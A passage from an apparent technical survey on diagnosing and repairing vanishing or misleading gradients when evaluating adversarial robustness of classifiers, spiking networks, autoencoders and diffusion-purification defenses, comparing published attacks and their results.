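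Raising the perturbation budget does not always reveal a masked gradient. When Gupta and Ajanthan raised it for their binary networks, the attack improved as it should, although other checks showed that the gradients were failing. They suspect the random first step of PGD was responsible. A failed test can also be hard to interpret. Pintor and colleagues removed the budget altogether for six published defenses, and an automatically tuned version of PGD still failed on 2 to 5 of 10 images for five of them and on all 10 for the sixth. The search gets stuck somewhere, but possibly far outside the normal budget of 8/255, so we cannot infer from these failures how much the published accuracies are overstated.

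The last comparison is with attacks that use no gradients. Athalye and colleagues suggest sampling 100,000 or more random points within the perturbation budget. If any of them fools the model when the gradient attack does not, the gradient attack has failed. If none does, that is only weak evidence of robustness, because random sampling is a weak attack. Square Attack, which tries random square-shaped changes and keeps those that help, is stronger. On a VGG-16 classifier with binary weights and activations, Gupta and Ajanthan found that accuracy was 78.01% under PGD and 16.67% under Square Attack. Because Square Attack uses less information about the model than PGD, its greater success means that PGD's search failed.

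On a ResNet-18 with the same kind of quantization, the order was reversed, with 8.57% for PGD and 21.45% for Square Attack. That comparison gave no sign of masking, even though PGD with rescaled logits breaks this network almost completely. Athalye and colleagues warn that their signs may not cover every case of masking. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) criticizes researchers for treating the absence of these signs as proof of robustness, particularly for defenses that inject random noise.

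### Gradients that are present but misleading

A gradient can also fail without being small. The table lists simple tests that help to separate the main cases.

| Problem | How it shows up | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| Rounding | 32-bit and 64-bit gradients differ | Rescale the logits or change the loss |
| Flat region | Both precisions agree, but larger random moves cause damage | More random starts, or a loss at another layer |
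| Randomized model | Repeated runs on one input give different gradients | Average over the model's randomness |
| Noisy loss | Repeated runs agree, but tiny input changes alter the gradient sharply | Average over nearby inputs |
| Wrongly computed gradient | The gradient disagrees with measured changes in the loss | A better approximation in the backward pass |

For the last row, the tester picks a random direction $v$ and a small step $h$, and compares $v^\top\nabla_x L$ with

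$$\frac{L(x+hv)-L(x-hv)}{2h}.$$

Both losses should be computed in 64-bit arithmetic, because rounding error may otherwise hide the difference between them. For randomized models, the random draws have to be the same for both.

Averaging the loss over nearby points can make an attack much more effective. One defense applies random transformations to each image before classifying it. Pintor and colleagues cut this defense's accuracy from 32% to zero by averaging the loss over random perturbations, running more steps and keeping the best image. They made similar changes to attack a network with a very noisy loss, averaging over 2,000 random neighbours of each point, and cut its accuracy from 67% to 9%. To detect this kind of noise, they evaluate the loss at 100 points within 0.001 of the image and flag a problem if it differs from the loss at the image by 10% or more on average.

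Wrong gradients often come from a step that has no useful derivative, such as rounding or JPEG compression. Athalye and colleagues replaced such a step with a similar, smooth function in the backward pass only. When they used the smooth function in both passes, the attack was much weaker or didn't work at all, because it was optimizing against a different model.

Spiking neural networks are a current example. Their units output 1 if their input exceeds a threshold and 0 otherwise, so the true slope is zero everywhere except at the threshold, where it is undefined. Attackers replace it with a "surrogate" slope, and *Attacking the Spike* (2022) found, in a comparison of seven surrogates, that the choice had a huge effect on attack success. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness for Spiking Neural Networks*, explain why the choice is difficult.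 A common surrogate is

$$g(u) = \frac{\alpha}{2\left[1+\left(\tfrac{\pi}{2}\alpha u\right)^2\right]},$$

where $u$ is the distance from the threshold and $\alpha$ sets how sharp the curve is. A large $\alpha$ imitates the real step more closely, but the slope vanishes for most units. At $u=1$, it is about 0.14 for $\alpha=1$ and 0.002 for $\alpha=100$.

Wang and colleagues therefore adapt $\alpha$ during the attack. For each unit, time step and image, they keep a running average of $|u|$ and make $\alpha$ roughly inversely proportional to it, so units far from their threshold get a wider curve. Adapting $\alpha$ substantially raised attack success across several training methods and architectures, and they conclude that earlier work significantly overestimated the robustness of spiking networks. Even with the better gradients, ordinary PGD had not fully converged after hundreds of steps,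 so they also changed the optimizer.

Their result also complicates a claim in *Quantifying How Training Gradient Sparsity Affect Spiking Neural Network Accuracy And Robustness* (2025) that sparse input gradients make some spiking networks genuinely more robust. The paper checks gradient norms to rule out gradient masking. But a spiking network's gradient depends on the surrogate function used to compute it, and a norm well above zero doesn't show that the gradient points in the right direction. Repeating the attack with adaptive surrogates would be a stronger test.

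### Saturated networks

In *Biologically inspired protection of deep networks from adversarial attacks*, Nayebi and Ganguli (2017) trained classifiers to saturate by adding a penalty that pushed the units of every layer into the flat parts of their activation functions. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, a saturated sigmoid network kept 94.43% accuracy under FGSM with a budget of 0.25, a ReLU network 94.59% and a convolutional network 98.45%. Their unsaturated counterparts kept between 0% and 5.62%. The saturated networks also beat networks trained on FGSM examples, which kept 81.71% to 91.04%.

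Nayebi and Ganguli also tried iterative attacks. For some pairs of digits, such as turning a 3 into a 7, 30 million steps of Adam failed to fool the saturated network. They attributed this to the network's geometry, since its output stayed almost constant over long distances between two images and then changed abruptly. However, the network classified 97% of ordinary test images correctly, so there were many images it recognized as a 7. The attacks had no limit on the size of the perturbation, so they were allowed to reach any of these images. Their failure to reach even one shows that the search was stuck.

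Brendel and Bethge trained similar three-layer networks and found that the gradient was exactly zero for 97.9% of the images, so FGSM left those images unchanged and each counted as a successful defense. The few nonzero gradient entries were about sixteen orders of magnitude smaller than in an ordinary network. To repair the attack on the sigmoid network, they reduced the gain of the sigmoids (the factor that multiplies their input) while computing the gradient, then tested the resulting images on the original network. Accuracy fell from 96.6% under plain FGSM to 1.7%. In the ReLU network, the softmax had saturated, and scaling down the last layer's activations cut accuracy from 98.0% to 8.4%.

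This is convincing evidence that the FGSM scores were an artifact, though Brendel and Bethge did not have the original code and could not test the original networks. It explains the failure of the iterative attacks less well. The image kept changing during the 30 million steps of Adam, so its gradients can't all have been zero. Those attacks also minimized the cross-entropy for the target class, which has a large gradient at the logits when the target's probability is near zero. The problem was probably in the hidden layers, where the remaining gradient may have been inaccurate or led to a poor local optimum.

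### Defensive distillation

Defensive distillation also produces a saturated output, but as a side effect of training. The defender trains a network with its logits divided by a temperature $T$ and uses the resulting probabilities as labels for a second network of the same size. The second network is trained with the same division, which the defender removes at test time. To produce confident predictions despite the division, the second network learns logits about $T$ times larger than normal. With $T=100$, the defense reduced the success rate of an existing attack that changes as few pixels as possible from 95% to about 0.5%.

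Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, found that the absolute values of the logits added up to 5.8 on average in an ordinary network and to 482 in a distilled one. In the distilled network, nearly all the softmax probabilities round to 0 or 1 in 32-bit arithmetic, and the gradient rounds to zero. Switching to 64 bits would recover some of the gradient, but the true-class term still disappears once the margin between the logits passes about 37, as it probably often does with logits this large.

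Taking the gradient at the logits instead of the probabilities keeps it from vanishing, but the existing attack still failed with this change because it used the wrong objective, which gave every logit equal weight. If brightening a pixel raised the target class's logit by 10 and also raised another class's logit from $-100$ to $-85$, the attack rejected the pixel, even though the other class's logit was still too low to affect the label.

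Carlini and Wagner instead divided the logits by $T$ and took the gradient of the resulting probabilities. With two smaller changes, the attack produced the chosen wrong label for 96.4% of the images and changed 4.7% of the pixels on average. The same attack succeeded on 86% of images against an ordinary network.

Their follow-up, *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016), replaced the loss altogether. For a target class $t$, the attacker minimizes

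$$\max\left(\max_{i\neq t} z_i - z_t,\ 0\right),$$

which reaches zero when the target's logit catches up with the largest of the others. The hopeless class no longer matters, because only the strongest rival counts. Attacks with this loss succeeded on every image they tried against distilled networks, on both MNIST and CIFAR-10.

They also compared the loss computed from logits with the same formula computed from probabilities. On ordinary MNIST networks with randomly chosen targets, the logit version succeeded on 100% of images, while the probability version succeeded on 44% to 74%, depending on how the attack kept pixels in range. The two losses reach zero at the same images, so the difference comes from the optimization. The result also shows that a softmax can hamper an attack on a network that was not designed to resist attacks.

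Distillation may have a small benefit that the 100% success rate doesn't show, because these attacks searched for the smallest change that worked instead of staying within a fixed budget. On CIFAR-10, distillation raised the average change needed from 0.33 to 0.60 in Euclidean distance and from 0.013 to 0.023 in L-infinity distance. The L-infinity average is still within the usual budget of 0.031.

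Carlini and Wagner report that FGSM still failed against distilled networks after they divided the logits by $T$, and they could not explain why. Even when the gradient is nonzero, a single large step along it may not help the attack.

More recent automated attacks can also make a network with vanished gradients look robust. When Pintor and colleagues ran the tuned version of PGD on a distilled network, the network's accuracy was 99% with the ordinary cross-entropy loss but 0% with a loss based on differences between logits.

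### Quantized networks

Gupta and Ajanthan studied networks with binary weights, which were not designed as a defense, and ran several checks before changing the loss. Neither more PGD steps nor a tuned step size improved the attack. Even with 20 random starts, accuracy under attack was 17.91% for the binary-weight ResNet-18 and 0% for the ordinary network. The clearest sign of a vanished gradient was that perturbations computed on an ordinary network fooled the binary network more often than perturbations computed on the binary network itself.

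They ruled out randomness because the networks have none, and they ruled out incorrectly computed gradients because the networks can be trained. The second argument is weak for networks that also have binary activations. The slope of these activations is zero almost everywhere, so training relies on an approximate gradient, which may be good enough for learning but still mislead an attack.

Their repair, rescaling the logits, needs a good value for the scale factor $\beta$. They choose it in one of two ways:

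- The Jacobian method sets $\beta$ to 1 divided by the mean singular value of the network's Jacobian, estimated from 100 images. It then lowers $\beta$ where necessary to keep the true class's probability at least 0.01 below 1.
- The Hessian method tries 100 values for each image and picks the one at which the input gradient changes fastest as the image changes.

On CIFAR-10, five binary-weight architectures had kept between 9.11% and 47.32% accuracy under PGD. Both methods reduced all five to zero.

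A further experiment shows how little desaturation was necessary. Gupta and Ajanthan chose $\beta$ only to keep the true class's probability a minimum distance below 1. The binary-weight ResNet-18 kept 9.61% accuracy with a minimum of $10^{-15}$, 0.04% with $10^{-9}$, and none with $10^{-5}$. This supports the view that an extremely saturated loss was the main problem for this network.

The same repair barely affected robust networks. The Hessian method lowered an adversarially trained binary network's accuracy under PGD from 41.34% to 40.67%. Ideally, repairing the gradient makes accuracy collapse if the gradient had vanished and hardly changes it if the model is robust. But a badly chosen $\beta$ can weaken the attack. Fixing $\beta$ at 0.1 raised the adversarially trained network's accuracy to 54.22%, so testers should try several values and keep the most damaging result for each image.

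Quantization doesn't always cause this problem. The 8-bit networks in *AERIAL* showed no sign of it. Gupta and Ajanthan also found no sign of it in binary ImageNet classifiers that kept their first and last layers in full precision and included extra scaling factors. Those factors may have kept the logits at a moderate size, but Gupta and Ajanthan did not test this.

### Why classifiers are easier to repair

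Most of these repairs act on the logits or the last layer, and they take little compute. In Gupta and Ajanthan's timings, a single-step attack took 0.0149 seconds per image without rescaling, 0.0160 with the Jacobian method and 0.0932 with the Hessian method. A tester doesn't have to choose a hidden layer or decide how to weight it, so for classifiers it makes sense to try these repairs before anything more elaborate.

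Relying on one replacement loss is still risky. The difference-of-logits-ratio (DLR) loss from Croce and Hein divides the gap between the true logit and the largest other logit by the gap between the largest and third-largest logits, so a common scale factor cancels out. Pintor and colleagues found a defense whose logits were often almost equal, which made the denominator tiny and saturated the DLR loss. The attack left 20% accuracy with this loss and 2% with the cross-entropy. *QShield* (2026), which tests classifiers that combine neural networks with simulated quantum circuits, also reports that the DLR loss and a simpler margin loss were much weaker than the cross-entropy. Running the attack with several losses and keeping the worst result for each image avoids having to guess which loss will work best.

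Dividing a classifier's logits by 100 does not change its decision, but autoencoders have no class logits to rescale. An autoencoder's output is the image itself, so any change to it changes the result the tester wants to measure. Some decoders end in a sigmoid that keeps pixels between 0 and 1. Measuring the deviation just before the sigmoid would avoid saturation there, but the attack might then waste its perturbation budget, for example by raising the sigmoid's input from 10 to 20 at a pixel that is already white.

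If the gradient vanishes only because it is too small for the number format, multiplying the loss by a large constant before backpropagation can keep the gradient from rounding to zero. This works for autoencoders as well as classifiers. Scaling the loss cannot restore a sigmoid slope that has already rounded to zero, and it does not change the gradient's direction.

Brendel and Bethge's method of reducing the gain doesn't need logits either, because it acts on the hidden units, but they tried it only on a three-layer network. In a deep autoencoder, small changes to the activations could build up from layer to layer until the gradient is that of a noticeably different function. If the layer-by-layer measurements show that the gradient collapses inside the encoder, the gradient of any loss computed from the output still has to pass back through the layer where the collapse happens.

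## Moving the loss to one intermediate layer

A loss computed from an earlier layer avoids that obstacle, because its gradient never enters the layers that come after it. The tester passes the clean and the perturbed image through the first $k$ layers only, a map written $\phi_k$, and measures how far apart the activations end up. *Revealing Hidden Vulnerabilities in Autoencoders through Gradient Signal Restoration* (2025), which describes the GRILL attack, defines this layer deviation as

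$$\delta_k = \Delta(\phi_k(x_a), \phi_k(x)).$$

Its gradient at the pixels is

$$\nabla_x \delta_k = J_1^\top J_2^\top \cdots J_k^\top\,\nabla_{h_k}\delta_k.$$

The gradient of a loss at layer $k$ does not include the Jacobians of layers $k+1$ to $n$, so a flat layer among them cannot shrink it. A flat layer among the first $k$ still blocks it. Suppose layer 7 of a ten-layer network has saturated completely. Losses at layers 7 to 10 then have zero gradient with respect to the pixels, while losses at layers 1 to 6 may have a useful one. A loss on the inputs to layer 7's activation functions also works, because the saturation occurs after them.

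An attacker who uses a loss at layer $k$ needs only the weights of the first $k$ layers. *Adversarial Attacks against Deep Saliency Models* (Borji, Che and colleagues, 2019) points out this practical benefit for networks that predict where people look in an image.

In an autoencoder, the latent attack suits models whose gradients vanish in the decoder. If the gradients vanish inside the encoder, the latent attack has the same problem as the output attack, and the loss has to move to an even earlier layer.

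### Movement without a guarantee of damage

A network with one input shows what the layer loss contributes. Let

$$h = x, \qquad y = S(20(h-1)),$$

where $S$ is the sigmoid, the clean input is $x=0$ and the budget is 1.2. The output's slope at the start is about 0.00000004, yet moving $x$ to 1.2 raises the output from almost zero to 0.98.

Some attacks on the output will miss this. A plain gradient step barely changes $x$. With Adam on the squared output deviation, starting from $x=0.01$, the gradient is about $5\times10^{-17}$, so far below Adam's constant $\epsilon$ that the step is about five billionths of its normal size. A sign attack from the same start would succeed because the gradient has the correct sign. But it would fail on the mirror-image network $y = S(20(1-h))$, whose clean output rounds to exactly 1 in 32-bit arithmetic, so the computed gradient is zero.

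The layer deviation here is $|h|$, which has a slope of 1 on one side of zero and $-1$ on the other, so any of these optimizers can increase it. Starting from $x=0.01$, the search reaches 1.2, which damages the output. Starting from $x=-0.01$, it reaches $-1.2$, where the layer deviation is also 1.2 but the output has changed by only 0.000000002. The layer loss lets the search move away from its starting point, but it has the same value at the harmless end of the range as at the harmful one.

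With one input, random restarts solve this easily, because half of all starting points lie on the right side and ten restarts all fail only about 0.1% of the time. The odds can be much worse with many inputs. If the damage requires 20 such inputs to rise together, and each keeps moving in the direction of its starting noise, about one start in a million succeeds.

A tester should therefore use the layer loss to search but pick the best image by its output deviation, even if later images have a larger layer deviation. It also makes sense to switch to the output loss once the layer loss has moved the search off the plateau, because the output's slope at $x=1.2$ is about 0.35, which is enough to guide the search.

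### Choosing the layer

The layer-by-layer gradient measurements suggest starting with the last layer before the collapse. If the loss were placed at a later layer, the gradient would have to pass through the flat region again. An earlier layer leaves more layers between the loss and the output, and each may discard some of the change that the attack used its perturbation budget to produce.

Borji and colleagues found that their attacks succeeded more often on deeper layers and always failed on the shallow layers that detect edges and fine texture. These shallow layers are easy to disturb, but later layers can apparently filter out the disturbance.

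*Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models* (2025) attacked DINOv2, a vision encoder trained without labels, one layer at a time, allowing an average (root-mean-square) pixel change of about 1% of the brightness range. Attacks on the last layer did the most damage to both classification and segmentation, as expected, since the networks that perform these tasks take its output as input. The middle layers gave the weakest attacks, so damage did not simply grow with depth. The success of the last-layer attacks also suggests that gradients had not vanished in this encoder, because a loss on the last layer should have done badly if they had collapsed in the later layers.

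*VIP* (2025), which alters images to hide information from vision-language models, attacks several layers of the image encoder together, starting from the first. In the encoder of BLIP2-T5, including more layers helped up to about layer 24, after which performance dropped sharply. The paper attributes this to attention in the later layers shifting towards global, abstract features, so that attacking those layers gives less control over what individual image patches convey. That explanation describes a mismatch between the loss and the goal, so gradients may have played no part in the drop.

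These results don't establish a single depth that works for all models. For a model without an obvious collapse, the safest approach is to try every layer on a few images, compare the output deviations and use the best layer for the full test. The final scores should come from images that weren't used to choose the layer, though a successful perturbation is still valid if they were.

### Choosing the distance

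The Euclidean distance is the usual choice for $\Delta$, but it is sensitive to how the layer scales its activations. If one unit varies over a range of 100 and the others over a range of 1, the attack may use most of its perturbation budget to change that unit, even if the next layer gives it almost no weight. Dividing each unit by its standard deviation over a set of clean images corrects for the difference in scale, but it doesn't identify which units matter.

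Cosine distance compares only the directions of the two activation vectors. It works well when the next layer normalizes the vector's length, as many transformer layers do, because changes in length then have no effect. It suits other networks less well. For example, if a perturbation changes a code from $(1,1)$ to $(3,3)$, the cosine distance is zero, although the decoder may produce a very different image.

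The Wasserstein distance measures how far probability mass has to move to turn one distribution into another. This is a natural choice for a variational autoencoder, whose encoder produces a normal distribution for each image. If the coordinates are independent, with means $\mu$ and standard deviations $\sigma$, the squared distance is

$$\|\mu_a-\mu\|^2 + \|\sigma_a-\sigma\|^2,$$

where $a$ marks the perturbed image. A Euclidean distance between the means alone would miss changes in the spread. For an ordinary layer, a tester might instead treat the activations as an unordered collection of numbers, but that throws away which unit has which value. The activations $(0,5)$ and $(5,0)$ would then be at distance zero.

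The choice of which vectors to compare can matter as much as the distance formula. A vision transformer produces one vector for each image patch, called a patch token, and often a class token that summarizes the image. According to *VEAttack* (2025), earlier attacks on CLIP, an encoder trained to match images with captions, maximized the Euclidean change in the class token. Large vision-language models typically take the patch tokens as input, so these attacks disrupt that input only indirectly. *VEAttack* instead targets the patch tokens with a cosine loss. It argues that a large Euclidean change may be concentrated in a few dimensions that the next layer hardly uses. But a few large coordinates can also dominate a cosine, so the switch to patch tokens seems better justified than the switch to a cosine loss.

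Borji and colleagues compared several losses on the hidden layers of saliency models. The losses produced different perturbations but similar outputs when the attack pushed the activations towards those of a chosen target image, but completely different outputs when the attack was untargeted and only pushed the activations away from the clean ones. Tests of autoencoders are usually untargeted, so it's worth running them with more than one distance.

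### Borrowing a direction from another attack

A plain distance between intermediate features doesn't favor any direction of change, but an attack can take a direction from an existing adversarial image. Huang, Katsman and colleagues (2019), in *Enhancing Adversarial Example Transferability with an Intermediate Level Attack*, do this for a different purpose: to fool other models whose weights the attacker can't read. An ordinary attack tends to exploit peculiarities of the model it was optimized on, and they expected changes to intermediate features to transfer better.

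Let $g$ be the change that an existing adversarial image causes at layer $k$, and $v$ the change caused by the new image. The attack maximizes the dot product $v\cdot g$, which rewards a large change only if it points roughly the same way as $g$. A second version rewards the length of $v$ and its alignment with $g$ separately, with an adjustable weight between them, but needs more tuning.

In the one-input example, a guide image with $h=0.1$ would turn the loss into $0.1h$, and every start would lead to the harmful end. But the guide has to come from an attack that already works to some extent. A guide with $h=-0.1$ would move every start in the wrong direction, and an output attack with a vanished gradient may produce guides that are no better than chance.

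The best layer for transfer is not always the best for a white-box test. Huang and colleagues measured how much the new perturbation enlarged the old one's effect at each depth, and chose the last layer where this ratio peaked. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, a momentum-based sign attack left a second network with 33.8% accuracy, and using the chosen layer lowered this to 30.6%. On the ResNet-18 itself, using that layer weakened the attack, leaving 11.3% accuracy compared with 5.7% under the ordinary attack. Using a layer closer to the output left only 2.3%.

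On all four networks attacked this way, targeting the best intermediate layer lowered accuracy by 0.7 to 5.6 points more than the ordinary attack on the network's own weights. Vanishing gradients are an unlikely explanation, because these were normally trained classifiers whose accuracy the ordinary attack had already reduced to between 1.5% and 6.4%. A feature loss can improve a search that was already working, so it is risky to infer from an improvement that the original gradient was broken.

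### Training a classifier on hidden features

Training a small classifier, or head, on the activations of layer $k$ can also give the layer loss a direction. In the one-input example, suppose the training images of one class have $h$ near 0 and those of the other have $h$ near 2. A head trained on them would learn a score that rises with $h$, so its gradient would point towards larger $h$, where the damage occurs. The method needs labels, so it doesn't apply directly to autoencoders.

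Yu, Gao and Xu (2021), in *LAFEAT*, built the best-known attack of this type. They freeze the model and attach a head to each residual block (a group of layers). Each head averages every feature map over the image and applies one linear layer, which they train on the ordinary training set. The attack then combines the head's logits $z_l$ with the model's own logits $z_o$:

$$z = (1-\beta)\frac{z_o}{\sigma_o} + \beta\frac{z_l}{\sigma_l}.$$

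Here $\sigma$ is the margin in each set of logits, meaning the true class's logit minus the largest other logit. The loss is the cross-entropy of $z$. Dividing by the margin keeps the softmax from saturating, because the true class's logit then always exceeds the next largest by exactly 1 in each set. If the perturbed image fools the head but not yet the model, the attack drops the head's logits and uses only the model's output logits.

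Yu, Gao and Xu choose a layer by trying each block with $\beta=0.5$. The second-to-last block was usually the best, though the sixth from the end was best for one defense. They then repeat the attack with several values of $\beta$ and with each wrong class as a target. The attack also uses momentum and a step size that shrinks steadily to zero.

They tested 20 published defenses on CIFAR-10 and 4 on CIFAR-100, using all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. They compared their attack with AutoAttack, Croce and Hein's ensemble of several attacks. The table gives the accuracy that each defense's designers reported and the defense's accuracy under each attack.

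| CIFAR-10 defense | Reported | AutoAttack | LAFEAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES | 56.43% | 53.08% | 52.98% |
| Neural level sets | 79.67% | 40.22% | 39.81% |
| Adversarial interpolation | 68.7% | 36.45% | 35.24% |
| Stylized adversarial defense | 78.68% | 13.42% | 11.16% |
| Manifold regularization | 77.68% | 1.35% | 0.22% |

LAFEAT was stronger than AutoAttack on all 24 defenses, but usually not by much. On 12 of the 20 CIFAR-10 defenses, the difference was between 0.06 and 0.16 percentage points, or 6 to 16 images, and the largest was 2.26 points. AutoAttack also produced most of the large drops from the reported accuracies.

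LAFEAT also needed fewer forward passes per image, at most 6,000 compared with AutoAttack's 8,300, and the heads added almost no computation to each pass. A version with 100,000 passes lowered accuracy by at most another 0.10 points, so the 6,000-pass version had already found nearly all the adversarial examples this method could find.

Vanishing gradients explain some of the gap between reported and measured robustness, but little of that part comes from the hidden layers. For neural level sets, accuracy under LAFEAT was about the same as under PGD on rescaled logits. Nearly all of the gradient masking was therefore in the softmax, and LAFEAT corrects that by dividing by the margin, which doesn't require its intermediate-layer heads.

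The clearest evidence on the heads comes from a smaller experiment, in which Yu, Gao and Xu trained a network on PGD examples and attacked it with and without latent features. The network's accuracy was 47.06% under PGD, 41.21% under LAFEAT without latent features, and 41.05% under the full LAFEAT attack. The heads accounted for 0.16 of the 6.01 percentage points separating PGD from the full attack.

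Latent features seem to matter more for some other defenses. In a test of every combination of LAFEAT's components on 14 defenses, the full attack beat AutoAttack on all 14, while the version without latent features beat it on 9. Adding the heads also lowered average accuracy more than adding any other component did. But that component included the search over $\beta$, so it gave the attack extra attempts on each image as well as a new loss, and some of the benefit may come from those attempts.

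Yu, Gao and Xu interpret their results as a weakness in the features. A defense can flatten the output loss around an image while the hidden features still change a lot. *Harnessing the Vulnerability of Latent Layers in Adversarially Trained Models* (2019) had already found that the hidden layers of adversarially trained networks remain highly vulnerable, even when the network resists attacks on its input. But an attacker who can only change pixels may not be able to produce the harmful hidden activations, and that paper's own latent attack performed only about as well as PGD. Neither study measured where gradients shrink, so they provide little evidence about whether a layer loss restores a vanished gradient in a deep encoder.

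Attacks can use trained heads on vision transformers as well as convolutional networks. *Attacking Attention of Foundation Models Disrupts Downstream Tasks* (2025) applies one shared classification head to the class token at every layer of a vision transformer. This avoids fitting a separate head for each layer, but the shared head may work poorly on early layers.

### Losses at intermediate diffusion steps

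Diffusion purification is a more demanding test of the vanishing-gradient explanation because it makes the path from the loss to the pixels extremely long. The defense adds random noise to an image, removes it with a diffusion model over many steps, and classifies the result. This is meant to remove the adversarial perturbation along with the noise. In *DiffAttack*, Kang, Song and Li (2023) note that purification and classification together can have thousands of layers, and argue that the gradient may vanish or explode during backpropagation.

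Their remedy is a loss at intermediate steps. At step $t$, let $x_t$ be the image while the defense is adding noise and $x'_t$ the image at the corresponding point while it is removing it. The attack maximizes

$$L_{\text{cls}} + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_t\left[\alpha(t)\,d(x_t,x'_t)\right],$$

where $L_{\text{cls}}$ is the ordinary classification loss, $d$ is a distance, and $\lambda$ and $\alpha(t)$ are weights. The second term pushes the denoising process off course. Kang and colleagues considered classifiers at the intermediate steps instead, but the existing classifier gave poor gradients on noisy images, and training one for each noise level was too expensive.

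On CIFAR-10, DiffAttack reduced the accuracy of a WideResNet-28-10 protected by DiffPure, a standard purification defense, to 46.88% at a budget of 8/255, compared with 70.64% for the previous attack. Applying the new loss at steps spread across the whole denoising process worked better than applying it at the same number of steps from only the first or last third. Kang and colleagues explain this as a trade-off between strong guidance and usable gradients, but they contradict themselves about whether the early or late steps have the gradient problem. By the chain rule, gradients from losses at earlier denoising steps pass through fewer steps on their way back to the pixels.

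The bigger difficulty is that DiffAttack changed both the loss and the way the gradient is computed, and either change could have produced the gain of almost 24 points. The previous attack approximated the gradient with the adjoint method, which saves memory by solving an additional equation backwards. DiffAttack computed the gradient exactly using checkpointing, which stores the image after each step and recomputes one segment of the network at a time.

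Later work suggests that the gradient computation was a problem. *ADBM* (2024) summarizes three flaws in earlier evaluations of DiffPure: the adjoint attack was flawed, a replacement with fewer denoising steps did not compute the full gradient, and an attack with checkpointing ran too few iterations or averaged over too few random draws. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023) had also found that PGD with averaged gradients was stronger than AutoAttack against these defenses.

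Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024), in *DiffBreak*, then found errors in the earlier checkpointing code. One was a rounding mismatch between the time steps of the forward and backward passes. On a CIFAR-10 image with DiffPure's usual 100 denoising steps, the resulting error was as large as the gradient itself. They corrected the code and ran the standard attack, with a loss on the classifier's output and nothing at the intermediate steps. Their comparison with published results for the same classifier and budget looks like this:

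| Gradient used against DiffPure | Loss at intermediate steps | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|
| Adjoint method | No | 70.64% |
| Earlier checkpointing code | No | 62.11% |
| Fewer denoising steps | No | 48.28% |
| Corrected checkpointing | No | 48.05% |
| DiffAttack | Yes | 46.88% |

The last two results in the table differ by 1.17 points and were measured on different sets of test images, so the table gives no reason to prefer the intermediate loss. The attack with fewer denoising steps came close to DiffAttack even though it is only an approximation and uses no intermediate loss.

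Kassis and colleagues also ran both attacks with the corrected gradients on 256 images, classifying each image by majority vote over several random purifications. Against DiffPure on CIFAR-10, both attacks left 39.45% accuracy. Against a second defense, GDMP, the intermediate losses helped slightly, leaving 14.45% instead of 16.8%, a difference of six images. On ImageNet with a DeiT-S classifier, they weakened the attack, leaving 42.21% accuracy compared with 32.81% for the standard attack. The extra term probably used part of the budget on deviations that did not change the label.

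The gradient was evidently still good enough to guide an attack after about a hundred denoising steps, so the number of layers was a poor guide to whether it had vanished. One likely reason the gradient remained useful is that each step adds a small update to the current image, much like a residual layer, which gives the gradient a direct path back.

An extreme case is MimicDiffusion, a defense that starts from pure noise and uses the input image only to guide the denoising. Computing its gradient requires second derivatives, which standard software leaves out by default. The defense's original evaluation reported 92.67% accuracy under attack for one classifier. With the missing derivatives restored, accuracy under the standard attack was 25.78% by majority vote. A missing gradient path looks much like a vanished gradient, but comparing the gradient with measured changes in the loss can reveal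 the missing path, and this check should come before trying a new loss.

In *DiffHammer*, Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024) offer a different explanation for the failed attacks. They argue that averaging gradients over all random purifications misdirects the search, and that an attack should concentrate on the vulnerable purifications. When Kassis and colleagues reran this method with corrected gradients, majority-vote accuracy was almost the same as under the standard attack for DiffPure and 8.6 points higher for GDMP. When a single error in ten purifications counted as a success, DiffHammer did better than the standard attack on DiffPure, leaving 10.16% accuracy instead of 17.19%. Kassis and colleagues attribute this improvement to random variation, though the difference amounts to 18 of 256 images.

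Recent evaluations have adopted exact gradients. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) tests purifiers on web pages shown to AI agents. It backpropagates an output loss through every denoising step of its diffusion defenses, then checks whether the attack has converged. For one purifier, continuing the attack to 180 iterations and adding a restart lowered accuracy by another 15 points on 20 pages.

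## Combining the losses of several layers

A loss at one layer works well if the tester knows which layer blocks the gradient. But one image may saturate layer 3 of an encoder and another layer 6, and a unit can also saturate partway through a search as the perturbation grows. A loss at layer 2 would give a gradient for both images, but later layers may filter out the resulting change.

Combining losses from several layers avoids having to pick a single layer. The tester can add the layer deviations, multiply them, or mix the two operations, and this choice determines how much each layer influences the search.

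### Adding the layer deviations

The summed loss is

$$L_{\text{sum}} = \sum_k w_k\,\delta_k,$$

where all the weights $w_k$ are 1 in the plain version. Some attacks on autoencoders already work this way. The latent attack that Krishnamurthy Ramanaik and colleagues use as a baseline on NVAE targets all levels of its latent code jointly.

Write $g_k$ for the gradient of $\delta_k$ with respect to the activations of layer $k$. With equal weights, backpropagation computes

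$$\nabla_x L_{\text{sum}} = J_1^\top\big(g_1 + J_2^\top\big(g_2 + J_3^\top(g_3 + \cdots)\big)\big).$$

Each layer loss adds its own gradient during the backward pass, so a saturated layer wipes out only the gradients from losses at that layer and later ones. One forward pass gives all the activations and one backward pass gives the whole gradient, so the attack takes little more computation than an ordinary output attack, though it also needs memory for the clean activations. But the Jacobian of layer 1, $J_1$, multiplies every term, so adding losses at later layers doesn't help if layer 1 is saturated.

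The plain sum depends on the scale of each layer's activations. Suppose that brightening a pixel changes the deviation of layer 2 at a rate of 50 and the deviation of layer 8 at a rate of $-0.5$. The attack brightens the pixel, even if layer 8 matters more to the output. If layer 8's activations were 1,000 times larger and the next layer's weights compensated for it, the network's output would be the same, but layer 8 would contribute $-500$ and the attack would darken the pixel. Dividing each deviation by the length of that layer's clean activation vector removes this dependence.

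### Multiplying by the output deviation

Krishnamurthy Ramanaik and colleagues use products instead. Their simpler loss, Latent Gradient Restoration (LGR), multiplies the deviation of the latent code, written $\delta_\phi$ here, by the output deviation:

$$L_{\text{LGR}} = \delta_\phi\,\delta^*.$$

Part of the motivation comes from work on certified robustness, which ties the robustness of a variational autoencoder both to how sharply the encoder and decoder can respond and to how far the code moves. The product rule gives

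$$\nabla_x L_{\text{LGR}} = \delta_\phi\,\nabla_x\delta^* + \delta^*\,\nabla_x\delta_\phi.$$

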